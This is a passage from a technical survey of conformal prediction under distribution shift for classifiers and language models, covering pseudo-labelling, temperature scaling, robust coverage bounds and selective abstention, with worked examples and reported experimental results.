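| Photographs that mislead classifiers | 3%, 3.4 | 27%, 15.1 | 30%, 10.1 |
| Wild animals | 84%, 3.9 | 88%, 5.5 | 89%, 5.6 |
| Cells | 84%, 81.8 | 90%, 137 | 93%, 177 |
| Satellite images | 87%, 6.2 | 96%, 15.3 | 94%, 16.4 |

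The method came close to or exceeded the target on four of the six datasets. On the misleading photographs, the sets grew but still missed the correct class most of the time. These experiments did not include language models either.

### Mixing top answers with random labels

Siahkali and colleagues analyse how much coverage pseudo-labels can lose. They assume that the share of each class stays the same, while the inputs within a class move a limited distance, as when photographs become noisier. If the user calibrates on the top answers, then

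coverage ≥ 1 − α − L(source) − K × ρ.

- L(source) is the classifier's average ramp loss on source data. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a clearly correct one, and in between for a narrowly correct one.
- ρ is a Wasserstein distance, the average distance that inputs of a class must move to turn their source distribution into the target one. The formula averages it over the classes.
- K is the most that the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival can change per unit of distance.

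The proof splits misses into two cases. Either the top answer's score is above the threshold, which happens with probability at most α, or the top answer is wrong, which happens with probability at most the ramp loss in the target domain. That loss exceeds the source loss by at most K × ρ.

With a 90% target, a source loss of 0.15 and K × ρ = 0.10, the bound guarantees 65% coverage. Even without shift, it guarantees only 75%, whereas calibrating on source labels would guarantee 90%.

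Adding slack τ to the threshold improves the bound:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − min{L(target), H(target) / (1 + τ/2)},

where H is the hinge loss, which keeps growing as mistakes get worse. If L(target) = 0.25, H(target) = 0.40 and τ = 6, the guarantee rises from 65% to 80%. But choosing τ this way requires the hinge loss in the target domain, which Siahkali and colleagues estimated from target labels in their experiment.

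Their practical method replaces some of the top answers with random labels:

1. Choose an entropy limit. Keep the top answer as the pseudo-label for inputs at or below it, and draw a random class for the rest.
2. Calibrate on source inputs with these labels, and use true source labels to check the coverage. Repeat this for various limits.
3. Choose the highest limit whose coverage is at least 1 − α.
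4. Label the target inputs in the same way with this limit, and compute the threshold.

A randomly chosen class usually has a low probability and therefore a high score. The more uncertain the classifier is in the target domain, the more random labels the method uses and the higher the threshold becomes. In the nine-prompt example, suppose prompts 8 and 9 get random labels with scores of 0.90 and 0.80. The threshold then rises from 0.20 to 0.80, which is enough to cover prompt 9. Prompts 3 and 6 remain uncovered because the model was confident in its wrong answers, which the method kept as labels.

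Coverage with this method is never lower than with top answers alone, but it can still be below 1 − α. Siahkali and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR), to which they added noise and changes in appearance. With an 80% target, coverage and average set size were:

| Images and noise strength | Source labels | Top answers | Mixed labels | Entropy scaling | True target labels |
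|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.7 | 72.1%, 0.73 | 78.4%, 0.80 | 90.1%, 0.97 | 98.9%, 2.01 | 79.8%, 0.81 |
| Digits, 2.0 | 23.9%, 0.41 | 33.4%, 0.80 | 52.5%, 2.27 | 61.7%, 3.11 | 80.3%, 5.52 |
| Photographs, 10 classes, 0.9 | 51.5%, 0.86 | 49.5%, 0.80 | 90.9%, 3.84 | 60.5%, 1.18 | 79.8%, 2.34 |
| Photographs, 100 classes, 0.3 | 75.4%, 4.52 | 42.0%, 0.80 | 93.1%, 15.23 | 94.8%, 17.30 | 79.6%, 5.76 |

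On the photographs with 100 classes, calibrating on the model's top answers was much worse than keeping the old threshold. Mixed labels helped in every row, but coverage ranged from 52.5% to 93.1%, and a user without target labels couldn't tell where in that range their own coverage fell.

The study did not test language models, and its bound would be hard to apply to them because text has no natural equivalent of moving an image a small distance. Distances between embeddings could be used instead, but the edited mathematics problems suggest that K would then be so large that the bound would guarantee almost nothing.

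### Predicting a temperature for a new task

A common remedy for overconfidence is to raise the temperature, which spreads the probability more evenly without changing the ranking of the answers. Users normally need labels to choose the temperature, but Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, predict it for a language model from unlabelled prompts:

1. Collect labelled prompts from several earlier tasks.
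2. Train a small network to turn the language model's internal vector for a prompt into a temperature. Average its output over the prompts of each task, and adjust the network until these averages give the correct answers a high probability.
3. For a new task, average the network's output over the unlabelled prompts and use the result as the temperature.

The method assumes that the link between internal vectors and the right temperature carries over from the earlier tasks. Shen and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on the 57 subjects of MMLU, treating each in turn as the new task. They also tested it on six datasets of questions with free-form answers. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points:

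| Temperature | MMLU | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.0 | 12.7 |
| One temperature fitted to the other tasks | 11.9 | 7.1 |
| Predicted by Thermometer | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Fitted to labels from the new task | 6.2 | 2.9 |

On MMLU, a single temperature fitted to the other subjects removed more than half of the gap, so most of the improvement came from using any reasonable temperature. Thermometer reduced the gap further, and did better than a temperature fitted to labels from the new subject when there were fewer than about 30 labels. On BIG-bench, which is more varied, it was not clearly better than the single temperature. For free-form answers, Thermometer prompts the model to say whether its own response is correct and calibrates the probability of "yes".

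Shen and colleagues measured calibration error in these experiments, not coverage. A user could combine their method with conformal prediction by giving each domain its own temperature, but would have to recompute the source threshold at the source temperature. In the nine-prompt example, the correct answer to prompt 3 has a probability of 0.02, and the top answer has 0.96. If the other two options have 0.01 each, a temperature of 2 changes the four probabilities to about 0.74, 0.11, 0.08 and 0.08. The correct answer would then enter the set at a cut-off of 0.10.

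Even a well-chosen temperature may not restore coverage. Calibration error depends only on the top answer, while coverage also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability when that answer is wrong.

### Scores from the model's internal layers

Another option is to keep the source threshold and look for a score that changes less between domains. The layer-based score that Wang and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro starts from this quantity:

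information at a layer = H(answer without the question) − H(answer with the question).

H is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p comes from applying the model's output step to that layer's internal vectors. To compute the score, the method:

1. samples several answers and adds up this information over all layers for each one;
2. rescales the totals for each question to run from 0 to 1;
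3. averages them over all samples that give the same answer;
4. takes the mean of this average and the answer's share of the samples, and subtracts it from 1.

Suppose 30 of 50 samples give answer B and 20 give answer C, and the rescaled information averages 0.5 for B and 0.9 for C. B has the larger share (0.6 against 0.4), but C gets the lower nonconformity score (0.35 against 0.45). Information from the layers can thus lead to a lower score for an answer that the model samples less often.

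Wang and colleagues compared this score with SConU-Pro, an earlier method that uses only the model's output, by calibrating on one subject and testing on another. Averaged over five models, the failure rate fell from 14.4% with SConU-Pro to 11.9% with this score, and the average set size fell from 2.17 to 1.80 answers. Both figures improved for every model, so larger sets cannot explain the lower failure rate.

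However, they give no target failure rate for these averages. A rate of 11.9% would slightly exceed a 10% limit but fall well below a 20% one. SConU-Pro was also the only baseline in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the layers.

This is the only method in this section that sets the threshold without target prompts. The user needs access to the model's internal vectors, which commercial services rarely provide, and must run the model on each sampled answer both with and without the question.

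### Labels from a second model

A second language model can act as a judge and pick the correct answer from the candidates for each target prompt. If the user calibrates on these picks, the answer set for a new target prompt contains the judge's pick with probability at least 1 − α, because the calibration picks come from the same domain and the same procedure. If the judge is wrong on a share ε of prompts, then

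coverage ≥ 1 − α − ε.

Whether coverage actually falls depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Suppose the correct answer has a score of at most 0.40 for 70% of target prompts, between 0.40 and 0.90 for 20%, and above 0.90 for 10%. Correct labels would give a threshold of 0.90 for 90% coverage. The judge in each row below is wrong on 10% of prompts:

| Judge's mistakes | Threshold | Coverage |
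|---|---|---|
| Accepts a confident wrong answer whenever the correct answer scores above 0.90 | Too low | 80% |
| Accepts a confident wrong answer on a random third of prompts where the correct answer scores above 0.40 | Too low | 85% |
| Picks an improbable wrong answer on a random tenth of all prompts | Too high | About 95% |

In the first two rows, the judge marks the answering model's mistakes as correct. These answers have low scores, so they lower the threshold, as pseudo-labels from the answering model do. The two models are likely to share mistakes if they were trained on similar texts. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the answering model's, the procedure becomes more cautious, as it did with the random label flips in *SCOPE*.

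Tests can hide this problem if a model judge also labels the test data, as in Hu and colleagues' tests of CoFact. A mistake that the judge makes in both calibration and testing doesn't show up in the measured error rate. On their medical questions, the judge had a reference answer, which limits the mistakes it can share with the answering model, but a target domain without labels has no reference answers.

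A judge is more useful if it has information that the answering model lacks. For example, a judge with access to both hospitals' treatment guidelines can label the same question differently at each hospital.

If experts check the judge on 100 randomly sampled prompts and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that ε is at most about 3%. Aiming for 93% coverage by the judge's labels is then enough for 90% actual coverage. If they find five mistakes, the upper limit for ε is slightly above 10%, and no coverage target is high enough to guarantee 90%. They could instead use the same 100 expert labels to set a threshold directly, and coverage would then vary between samples with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

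## Guarantees for a stated range of shifts

Distributionally robust conformal prediction makes answer sets large enough to reach the intended coverage in every target domain within a stated range of shifts. This leaves a margin for the change of domain, much as aiming for 93% coverage by a judge's labels leaves a margin for the judge's mistakes. The user has to state a limit on the size of the shift but doesn't need to estimate the shift itself.

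### A margin on the coverage target

In the simplest version, the user assumes that the distribution of correct answers' scores changes by at most ε in total variation distance. Any threshold then loses at most ε of its coverage, so calibrating on the source domain for

1 − α + ε

guarantees at least 1 − α in the target domain. With α = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the 95% quantile of the source scores instead of the 90% quantile. If ε is above 0.10, even a threshold higher than every source score is not enough, because more than 10% of correct answers in the target domain could score higher still. Only the set of all answers is then safe.

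The margin allows for the worst case, in which every change moves a correct answer from below the threshold to above it, but most shifts are milder. When the share of hard prompts rises from 20% to 80%, coverage at the source threshold falls by 15 points. ε must therefore be at least 0.15, and with that margin only the set of all answers can guarantee 90% coverage. But the threshold that restored 90% coverage for this mix covers 98% of easy prompts and 88% of hard ones. Its source coverage is 96%, so a margin of 6 points would have been enough.

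### Limits on the density ratio

Total variation distance depends only on how much probability moves, so it can treat a common score becoming slightly more common the same as a rare score becoming much more common. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses f-divergences, which average a penalty f(r) over the source scores, where r is a score's probability in the target domain divided by its probability in the source domain. A common choice is f(r) = ½(r − 1)², a version of the chi-squared divergence that penalises the change in the rare score more.

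Take a threshold that covers a share β of the source scores. The smallest shift that lowers coverage to z multiplies the probability of every covered score by z/β and that of every other score by (1 − z)/(1 − β). Its divergence is (z − β)² / (2β(1 − β)). Setting this equal to the user's limit ρ gives the lowest possible coverage in the target domain:

g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)).

The user solves g(β) = 1 − α for β and sets the threshold at that quantile. For a 90% target, the formula gives:

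| Limit ρ | Lowest coverage without a margin | Quantile needed | Fewest labels for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.8% | 93.5% | 15 |
| 0.05 | 80.5% | 96.1% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 76.6% | 97.3% | 36 |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 99.2% | 118 |

The quantile never reaches 100%, so enough labels always give a finite threshold. But the divergence is infinite if the target domain contains scores that never occur in the source domain. If the limit ρ is smaller than the true divergence, the guarantee weakens gradually. For example, when ρ = 0.01 and the true divergence is 0.05, coverage is still at least 85.7%.

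Under covariate shift, the score distributions diverge no more than the prompt distributions do, and unlabelled prompts are enough to estimate the prompt divergence. In the easy/hard example, this divergence is 1.125, so the method uses the 99.6% quantile and needs at least 243 labels, although the 96% quantile would be enough. Reweighting is more efficient here because it uses the direction of the shift as well as its size.

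Cauchois and colleagues choose ρ without any target data, by looking for source examples on which the model does badly:

1. Represent each input by numerical features and pick a random direction in the feature space.
2. Cut slices at right angles to this direction. Among those with at least a given share of the calibration examples (a third in one experiment), find the slice with the lowest coverage.
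3. Repeat this for many directions, and raise the threshold until the worst slice reaches the coverage target in, say, 95% of them.
4. Compute the ρ that corresponds to this threshold.

The method is based on the idea that future data may differ from present data as much as parts of the present data differ from each other. Cauchois and colleagues call it heuristic. A new domain can easily be harder than any part of the old one.

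They tested the robust method on new image test sets that other researchers had built by repeating the original procedures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With standard calibration, prediction sets contained the correct label for 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images, against a target of 95%, and for 80% of the new ImageNet images, against a target of 90%. The robust method gave higher coverage with prediction sets that were not much larger.

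The experiments used nine tabular datasets with artificial shifts and a fixed divergence limit of ρ = 0.01. On five of the datasets, the method raised average coverage above the 95% target, which standard calibration had missed. However, the reported divergences for those five all exceeded the limit, ranging from 0.02 to 0.05 on four datasets and reaching 3.65 on the fifth. The method still met the target because these shifts reduced coverage less than the worst-case shifts of the same size would have, so the result does not show that 0.01 was the right limit.

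### Separate limits for prompts and answers

When a single limit covers shifts in both prompts and answers, much of the margin goes to changes in the prompts, which the user can observe. Ai and Ren (2025), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, correct for those changes by reweighting and keep the margin for conditional shift, so ρ limits how far the distribution of correct answers may change for any given prompt. They compute β from g(β) = 1 − α as before, but take the threshold from the weighted scores.

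With total variation distance, β is again 1 − α + ε. In the nine-score example with α = 0.2, a new prompt with a density ratio of 1.5 had a weighted threshold of 0.90, where the running total was 85%. An ε of up to 0.05 therefore leaves the threshold at 0.90, and a larger ε makes it infinite.

Ai and Ren tested the method on simulated and tabular data. In one test, they used New York census data to calibrate a model that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000, then applied it to South Dakota. Standard calibration and reweighting alone both missed the 80% coverage target, though reweighting came closer. A joint limit on the shift was far too cautious, while treating the shifts separately came close to the target for a wide range of ρ.

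The assumption is harder to defend for factual questions, because the limit must hold for almost every prompt. For example, the probability that "21" is the correct legal age for buying alcohol is 0 in Britain and 1 in the United States. For that prompt, the total variation distance is 1 and the chi-squared divergence is infinite. A few such questions violate any useful limit, even if every other answer stays the same.

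A limit on the share of prompts whose correct answer has changed would suit factual questions better. If that share is at most 2% and the density ratios are exact, raising the coverage level by 2 percentage points after reweighting is enough to maintain the original target.

### Limits on how far scores move

Some shifts change almost every score slightly. If all correct answers have one of a few possible scores and each score rises by 0.01, the total variation distance can be 1, although raising the threshold by 0.01 would restore coverage. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow for this with two limits. Applied to scores, a share ε may change in any way, and the rest may move by at most r. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the resulting threshold as

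the (1 − α + ε) quantile of the source scores + r.

In the nine-score example with α = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the threshold is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. The question with option probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 then gets all four options, compared with three if r were zero.

Aolaritei and colleagues start from limits on shifts in the inputs and labels and show that these imply limits on shifts in the scores. They tested this on images, where a slight change of texture is a natural example of a small move. Small moves are harder to define for text, as the edited mathematics problems showed, so a user would have to set r for the scores directly.

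Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, limit only how far the scores move on average, W. They show that coverage changes by at most √(2LW), where L is the highest density of the source scores. If L = 2 and scores move by 0.01 on average, coverage could fall by as much as 20 points, because many scores may lie just below the threshold.

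Their method reduces W by reweighting and by training on several labelled domains. On six datasets with numerical outcomes, it reduced the coverage gap to 3.2%, and its prediction sets were 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. The target domain was always a mixture of the training domains, so these tests did not include a new domain.

### Bounds from the scores of all candidates

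*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) uses unlabelled target data to bound the loss of coverage. Even without labels, the correct candidate's score must lie between the lowest and highest candidate scores for that prompt. For any threshold, coverage on the target domain is therefore at least the share of prompts whose prediction set contains every candidate, and at most the share whose set is not empty.

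This holds under any shift, as long as the correct answer is among the candidates, but is rarely informative. If 5% of the sets contain every option and 2% are empty, coverage lies between 5% and 98%.

Their theorem applies the same idea to all thresholds at once. It bounds the total coverage gap, which is the difference between source and target coverage averaged over all values of α. When source coverage lies between the two extremes at every threshold, the bound is the average width of the range.

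To get a narrower range, Correia and Louizos replace the extremes with two kinds of pseudo-label. They draw one from the model's probabilities, as if these were accurate, and the other uniformly at random, as if the probabilities were uninformative. In their experiments, the true scores usually fell between the scores from these two kinds of pseudo-label, but nothing guarantees this. Suppose the model gives its top-ranked treatment a probability of 90% on every question at the two hospitals. The range for how often that treatment is right is then 50% to 90%, which includes the true figure at one hospital (60%) but not at the other (95%).

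The method then looks for weights on the calibration scores that make the bound as small as possible, and computes a weighted threshold.

The main tests were on images, with 300 labelled source images and 300 unlabelled target images. With a 90% target, coverage and average set size were:

| Images | No correction | Estimated density ratios | Lowest and highest scores | Two pseudo-labels | Best achievable |
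|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | 79.6%, 24 | 80.3%, 26 | 85.2%, 38 | 88.2%, 46 | 90.0%, 52 |
| Mildly corrupted photographs | 78.7%, 3 | 84.0%, 5 | 92.7%, 18 | 94.8%, 29 | 89.8%, 11 |
| Severely corrupted photographs | 29.8%, 3 | 48.2%, 29 | 74.7%, 151 | 84.0%, 266 | 89.7%, 339 |

Both versions recovered much more coverage than density ratios did, though neither reached the target on the severely corrupted photographs. Correia and Louizos acknowledge that the bounds are loose. They warn that the learned weights can do harm when there is little or no shift, and advise users to check for a shift first, possibly with unlabelled data.

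### Thresholds that hold for many mixes

A user can also define the range of shifts by listing the features of prompts that may become more or less common. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, do this for claim filtering. The user chooses features such as topic or length, and the function class consists of all weighted sums of these features. The threshold is itself a function from this class, so it varies with the prompt:

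1. Suppose that the new response has some nonconformity score S.
2. Fit a function g from the class to the n calibration scores and S by minimising the pinball loss, so that about a share 1 − α of the scores lie at or below it.
3. Find the largest S that is still at or below g's value for the new prompt. Delete every claim whose confidence score is below this cut-off.

Joshi and colleagues' method relies on the same property of the pinball loss, but its coverage is only approximate with limited data. Here, the fit includes the new response's own score, so the guarantee is exact with a small random adjustment to the cut-off. A share 1 − α of filtered responses in the target domain is acceptable under every covariate shift whose density ratio is in the class, and the user needs no target prompts.

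If the features are indicators for easy and hard prompts, each group gets its own threshold and coverage stays at 90% for any mix of the two. If the features are a constant and the prompt's length, the class contains density ratios that are linear in length, but it doesn't cover a shift to a new subject with prompts of the same length. Adding features covers more shifts, but Cherian and colleagues note that a large class can slow the computation and reduce the number of claims kept.

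They tested the method on language-model output, starting with short biographies of 8,516 people written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. A model checked the claims against Wikipedia, and a filtered biography was allowed up to three false claims. With standard filtering, the error rate depended on how often people viewed the person's Wikipedia page. The new method came close to the target in every popularity group by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. The smallest group made up 1.5% of the data, or about 88 of the 5,890 calibration biographies.

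On medical questions, a filter using recurrence counts kept only 24% of the claims at a 90% guarantee. Learning a better combination of four confidence scores raised the share kept to 39%. Cherian and colleagues also tried lowering the stated probability for each response until the filter could keep about 70% of the response's claims. An answer about shingles vaccination lost nearly all its content at 90% and almost none at 63%. The stated probabilities, mostly between 50% and 85%, closely matched the measured share of correct responses, although GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the labels.

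Both experiments split one dataset at random, so neither tested a new domain. The biography result should extend to other mixes of the same popularity groups, provided the biographies within each group stay similar. But when Hu and colleagues tested CoFact, the conditional filter far exceeded its error limit as the mix moved towards less-viewed pages. The guarantee rules out such a large excess if the density ratio belongs to the class, so the features in that test probably did not capture the shift, or another of the method's assumptions did not hold.

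A very flexible class is also a risky default. Correia and Louizos applied the same underlying method to images, using a general-purpose class based on distances between inputs. On corrupted photographs, the prediction sets contained the correct label 85% to 89% of the time, but they included about 550 to 750 of the 1,000 labels. On images of wild animals, coverage was only 68%.

### Who sets the limit

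A bound on the shift in the joint distribution of prompts and answers must be at least as large as the shift in the prompts alone. If a classifier distinguishes equal numbers of source and target prompts with 95% accuracy, the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions is at least 0.90. Such accuracy is plausible for text, and allowing for a shift of 0.90 would leave the set of all answers as the only prediction set with a guarantee.

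A limit on the scores of correct answers can be much smaller, but we cannot justify it from unlabelled prompts. Those scores can differ between the two hospitals by 0.35 in total variation distance, even though the prompts are identical.

Labels from other domains provide better evidence, because a user can measure how far the scores shift from the source domain to each of K other domains. If the new domain is exchangeable with those K, its shift exceeds the largest of theirs with probability at most 1/(K + 1), which is 5% for 19 domains. This is the rank argument behind split conformal prediction, applied to domains instead of prompts. Exam benchmarks with many subjects could supply the 19 domains, but the bound is not guaranteed to hold for a hospital's questions, because they are not a random draw from a list of exam subjects.

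Ai and Ren suggest estimating the limit from a few target labels or, if there are none, reporting results for a range of limits. In the nine-score example with α = 0.2, the set for the four-option question has one answer if ε = 0, three if 0 < ε ≤ 0.1, and all four if ε is larger. A doctor who sees all three sets knows that the single answer is justified only if the scores have not shifted.

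## Declining to answer when calibration does not carry over

When a user cannot justify any limit on the domain shift, the remaining option is to decline. A system can decline to answer a single prompt that looks unlike the calibration data, or its operator can decline to give any guarantee for the target domain. In an early example, Kamath and colleagues (2020) studied selective question answering under domain shift. They used a learned calibrator, a second model that learns when the first model's answers are likely to be right, as Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Certify or Refuse*.

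### Testing a single prompt

A test for unusual prompts needs a number u that is larger the more unusual a prompt is. The user computes it for n source prompts and for the new one. The conformal p-value is then

p = (1 + number of source prompts with uᵢ ≥ u_new) / (n + 1).

The rank argument behind split conformal prediction also applies here. The p-value is at most δ only if u_new is among the δ(n + 1) largest values, which happens with probability at most δ for a prompt exchangeable with the source prompts. A user who declines every prompt with p ≤ δ therefore declines at most a fraction δ of source-domain prompts.

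An ordinary answer set consists of the candidates whose p-value, computed from the nonconformity scores, is above α. But a test on prompts can be run without correct answers.

Suppose nine source prompts have u values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1:

| u of the new prompt | Source prompts at least as unusual | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

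With δ = 0.1, the system declines to answer only the third prompt. The p-value cannot be below 0.1 with nine source prompts, so a test with δ = 0.05 needs at least 19.

The guarantee limits only false alarms. It does not ensure that the test catches any minimum share of target prompts, or limit the errors among those it lets through. The test declines the same prompts at the two hospitals with identical questions.

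### Declining uncertain questions

*SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the entropy of the model's output as u. Its test therefore detects questions for which the model's output is unusually uncertain, whatever the topic. The system declines questions with a low p-value and builds ordinary answer sets for the rest.

A second version, SConU-Pro, counts a source prompt only if its own answer set, calibrated on the other source prompts, contains the correct answer. Suppose the prompt with u = 1.1 in the example fails this check. The new prompt with u = 1.0 then has a p-value of 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the system declines it. Leaving prompts out can only lower the p-value, so δ no longer limits false alarms. If a share α of the source prompts fail the check, the system may decline up to about α + δ of ordinary source prompts.

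The main test ran Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, calibrating on one subject and testing on the others, with a tolerated failure rate of 28%. With calibration on psychology questions, the answer sets usually missed the correct answer more often than that, and on mathematics they missed it 83% of the time. Filtering with the entropy test lowered the failure rate on mathematics to 15%. With SConU-Pro, failure rates stayed within the limit for every pair of subjects.

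The main results do not include the share of questions that the filter removed, but the failure rates imply a minimum. If the threshold was the same before and after filtering, the sets covered only 17% of all mathematics questions. Covered questions make up 85% of the accepted ones, so the system accepted at most 0.17/0.85 = 20% of the questions and declined at least 80%.

Wang and colleagues also report that filtering brings failure rates within the limit when calibration and test questions come from the same subject. For Qwen-2-7B on health questions with a 10% limit, the average failure rate fell from 10.2% to 9.4%. But random splits of one subject are exchangeable, so an average of 10.2% over 100 overlapping splits is within the range expected by chance and is weak evidence that there were outliers to remove.

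### Declining answers that change easily

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, propose a statistic for models trained on a specialty. They expect such a model to store what it knows about its specialty redundantly, so that its answers survive some damage to the network. The test works as follows:

1. Record the model's answer, and find the 30 most active neurons in one layer at the last token.
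2. Switch off five of these neurons, then ten, and so on, and generate a new answer each time.
3. Stop when a GPT-4o model judges that the meaning of the answer has changed. The fraction of the layer's neurons switched off by then is the dropout tolerance.
4. Use 1 − dropout tolerance as u, and compute a p-value from prompts in the model's specialty.
5. Repeat this for three layers and merge the p-values.

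The p-values come from the same prompt and may be related, so their average is not a valid p-value. Twice the average is valid under any kind of dependence. For example, p-values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11 have an average of 0.06, so the combined p-value is 0.12.

The tests used EYE-LLaMA, a model for ophthalmology, and MentaLLaMA, one for mental health. The unfamiliar prompts were questions about Covid-19 research (COVID-QA) and medical entrance exams (MedMCQA). The table gives the probability that a random unfamiliar prompt looks more unusual than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is chance:

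| Method | EYE-LLaMA, Covid-19 | EYE-LLaMA, exams | MentaLLaMA, Covid-19 | MentaLLaMA, exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw u, early layer | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| p-value, early layer | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Three layers merged | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The jump from the first row to the second is puzzling, because a p-value from one layer ranks prompts in the same order as u, so the two rows should be nearly equal. They must differ in some other way, perhaps in how they treat prompts whose answer never changed, for which u is undefined. The second row is the fairer comparison, and merging adds 2 to 8 points over it.

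False alarms stayed within the limit for EYE-LLaMA but exceeded it for MentaLLaMA at the higher values of δ. Gupta and colleagues attribute the excess to calibration data that did not represent the specialty well enough. Their pseudocode also omits the doubling, which could be another cause if the experiments followed the pseudocode.

The test may partly detect a question's format instead of its subject. In an experiment on ophthalmology questions, multiple choice made up 41% of the questions whose answers changed after ten or fewer neurons were switched off, but only 10% of those that needed more than 30. All of the MedMCQA questions are multiple choice. The study also did not measure whether declining the flagged prompts would have removed wrong answers.

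### Unfamiliar prompts and wrong answers

Declining unfamiliar prompts raises coverage on the remaining prompts only if coverage is lower on the unfamiliar ones. Suppose 40 of 100 target prompts are unfamiliar, and the answer sets cover 80% of those and 70% of the familiar ones. Overall coverage is 74%. If the system declines all the unfamiliar prompts, coverage falls to 70%.

A prompt's distance from the calibration data can easily fail to predict whether a model will answer correctly. The model may have read plenty about a disease that is absent from the calibration questions, and still fail on an edited version of a familiar mathematics problem. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a prompt's distance from familiar data predicts errors in two small Qwen3 models. The distance scored 0.54 and 0.50, where 0.5 is chance.

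Another test used familiar questions with the correct option removed, so that every answer was wrong. The distance depended only on the question text, which had not changed, so it flagged none of the questions as unfamiliar.

When a model declines prompts, its coverage also describes only the prompts it answers. If a hospital's model declines all questions about rare diseases, the hospital may still report 90% coverage, but that figure excludes patients with those diseases.

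Even without any shift, coverage among accepted prompts can differ from the target. If the answer sets miss the correct answer for a share α of all prompts and the system declines a share r, the misses may all be among the accepted prompts. The miss rate there can then reach α/(1 − r), which is 20% for α = 0.1 and r = 0.5. A filter that removes mostly hard prompts lowers the miss rate among accepted prompts instead.

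The user can restore the guarantee for the source domain by running the calibration prompts through the filter that decides which prompts to answer, then computing the threshold from those that pass. The user must fix the filter beforehand, using separate prompts. For the guarantee to hold in the target domain, the accepted target prompts must also have the same distribution of scores as the accepted calibration prompts, and no test on prompts alone can confirm this.

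### Limiting the errors among answered prompts

Many systems either give one answer or decline to answer. The important quantities are then the share of prompts answered and the share of those answers that are wrong. Papers on selective prediction call the first share "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of answer sets. If a system answers 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 wrong, its error rate on answered questions is 10%, although wrong answers make up only 4% of all questions.

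Saeed and colleagues tested this kind of abstention on language models that choose from a fixed list of options. A small model predicts the risk of an error from signals such as entropy, the gap between the two most likely options and the number of options. The system answers if the risk is below a cut-off, which it sets with labelled data:

1. Order the possible cut-offs from strict to permissive.
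2. For each one, compute an upper 90% confidence limit for the error rate among the calibration prompts it would answer.
3. Stop at the first cut-off whose limit is not below α, and use the last one that passed. If none passes, decline everything.

They calibrated on familiar tasks such as news topics and sentiment, and for some rules also on two additional datasets that stood in for a shift. They then tested on nine shifted sets, including bank customers' requests with 77 options, and repeated this for three training runs. With α = 0.10, the results were:

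| Rule | Qwen3-0.6B: answered, error rate | Tests above 10% | Qwen3-4B: answered, error rate | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified cut-off | 43%, 16.0% | 15 of 27 | 56%, 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Learned risk score, certified cut-off | 38%, 6.4% | 5 of 27 | 56%, 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| Full method | 33%, 5.2% | 4 of 27 | 60%, 6.2% | 6 of 27 |
| Answer if the conformal set has one option | 54%, 24.5% | 14 of 27 | 74%, 12.1% | 9 of 27 |

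The last rule did badly partly because conformal prediction limits how often the prediction set misses the correct answer across all prompts, but doesn't limit the error rate among prompts whose set contains only one option. The full method adds more signals and uses a stricter cut-off for unfamiliar prompts where one is available, but it did not clearly improve on the learned risk score.

The average error rates may understate the errors a user would see, because a test set on which the rule allows no answers counts as zero error. In simulated prompt streams on MMLU, where the models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, the learned risk score had an error rate of 27% with the smaller model and 16% with the larger one.

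At α = 0.05, the full method had no violations, but it answered none of the shifted prompts with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. Even with no mistakes, a cut-off needs at least 45 answered calibration prompts to pass at α = 0.05, compared with 22 at α = 0.10. Saeed and colleagues call the result at α = 0.05 vacuous and state that no guarantee of this kind is possible for unseen shifts.

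### Two promises for a whole domain

A limit on errors alone is easy to meet by answering almost nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore require two promises about the target domain:

- at most a share α of the returned answers are wrong;
- the system answers at least a share β of the prompts.

The procedure either certifies a cut-off or certifies none, and the probability that it certifies one that violates either requirement is at most δ.

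The user can check a promised answer rate on unlabelled target prompts by counting how many pass the cut-off. Checking a promised limit α on the error rate among answers requires labels. Under covariate shift, these can come from source-domain examples weighted by density ratios. If each wrong answer counts as 1 − α and each correct one as −α, the weighted error rate is at most α exactly when the weighted total is not positive. For example, with α = 0.1 and equal weights, 8 wrong answers out of 100 give 8 × 0.9 − 92 × 0.1 = −2, so this sample meets the limit. To certify that the limit holds in the target domain, the total must be far enough below zero that chance is unlikely to explain it.

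There is a largest share of prompts that any system can answer within the error limit. Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of easy prompts, which make up 40% of the target domain, and on 25% of the others. With α = 0.1, the system can answer all the easy prompts and use up the remaining error allowance on others:

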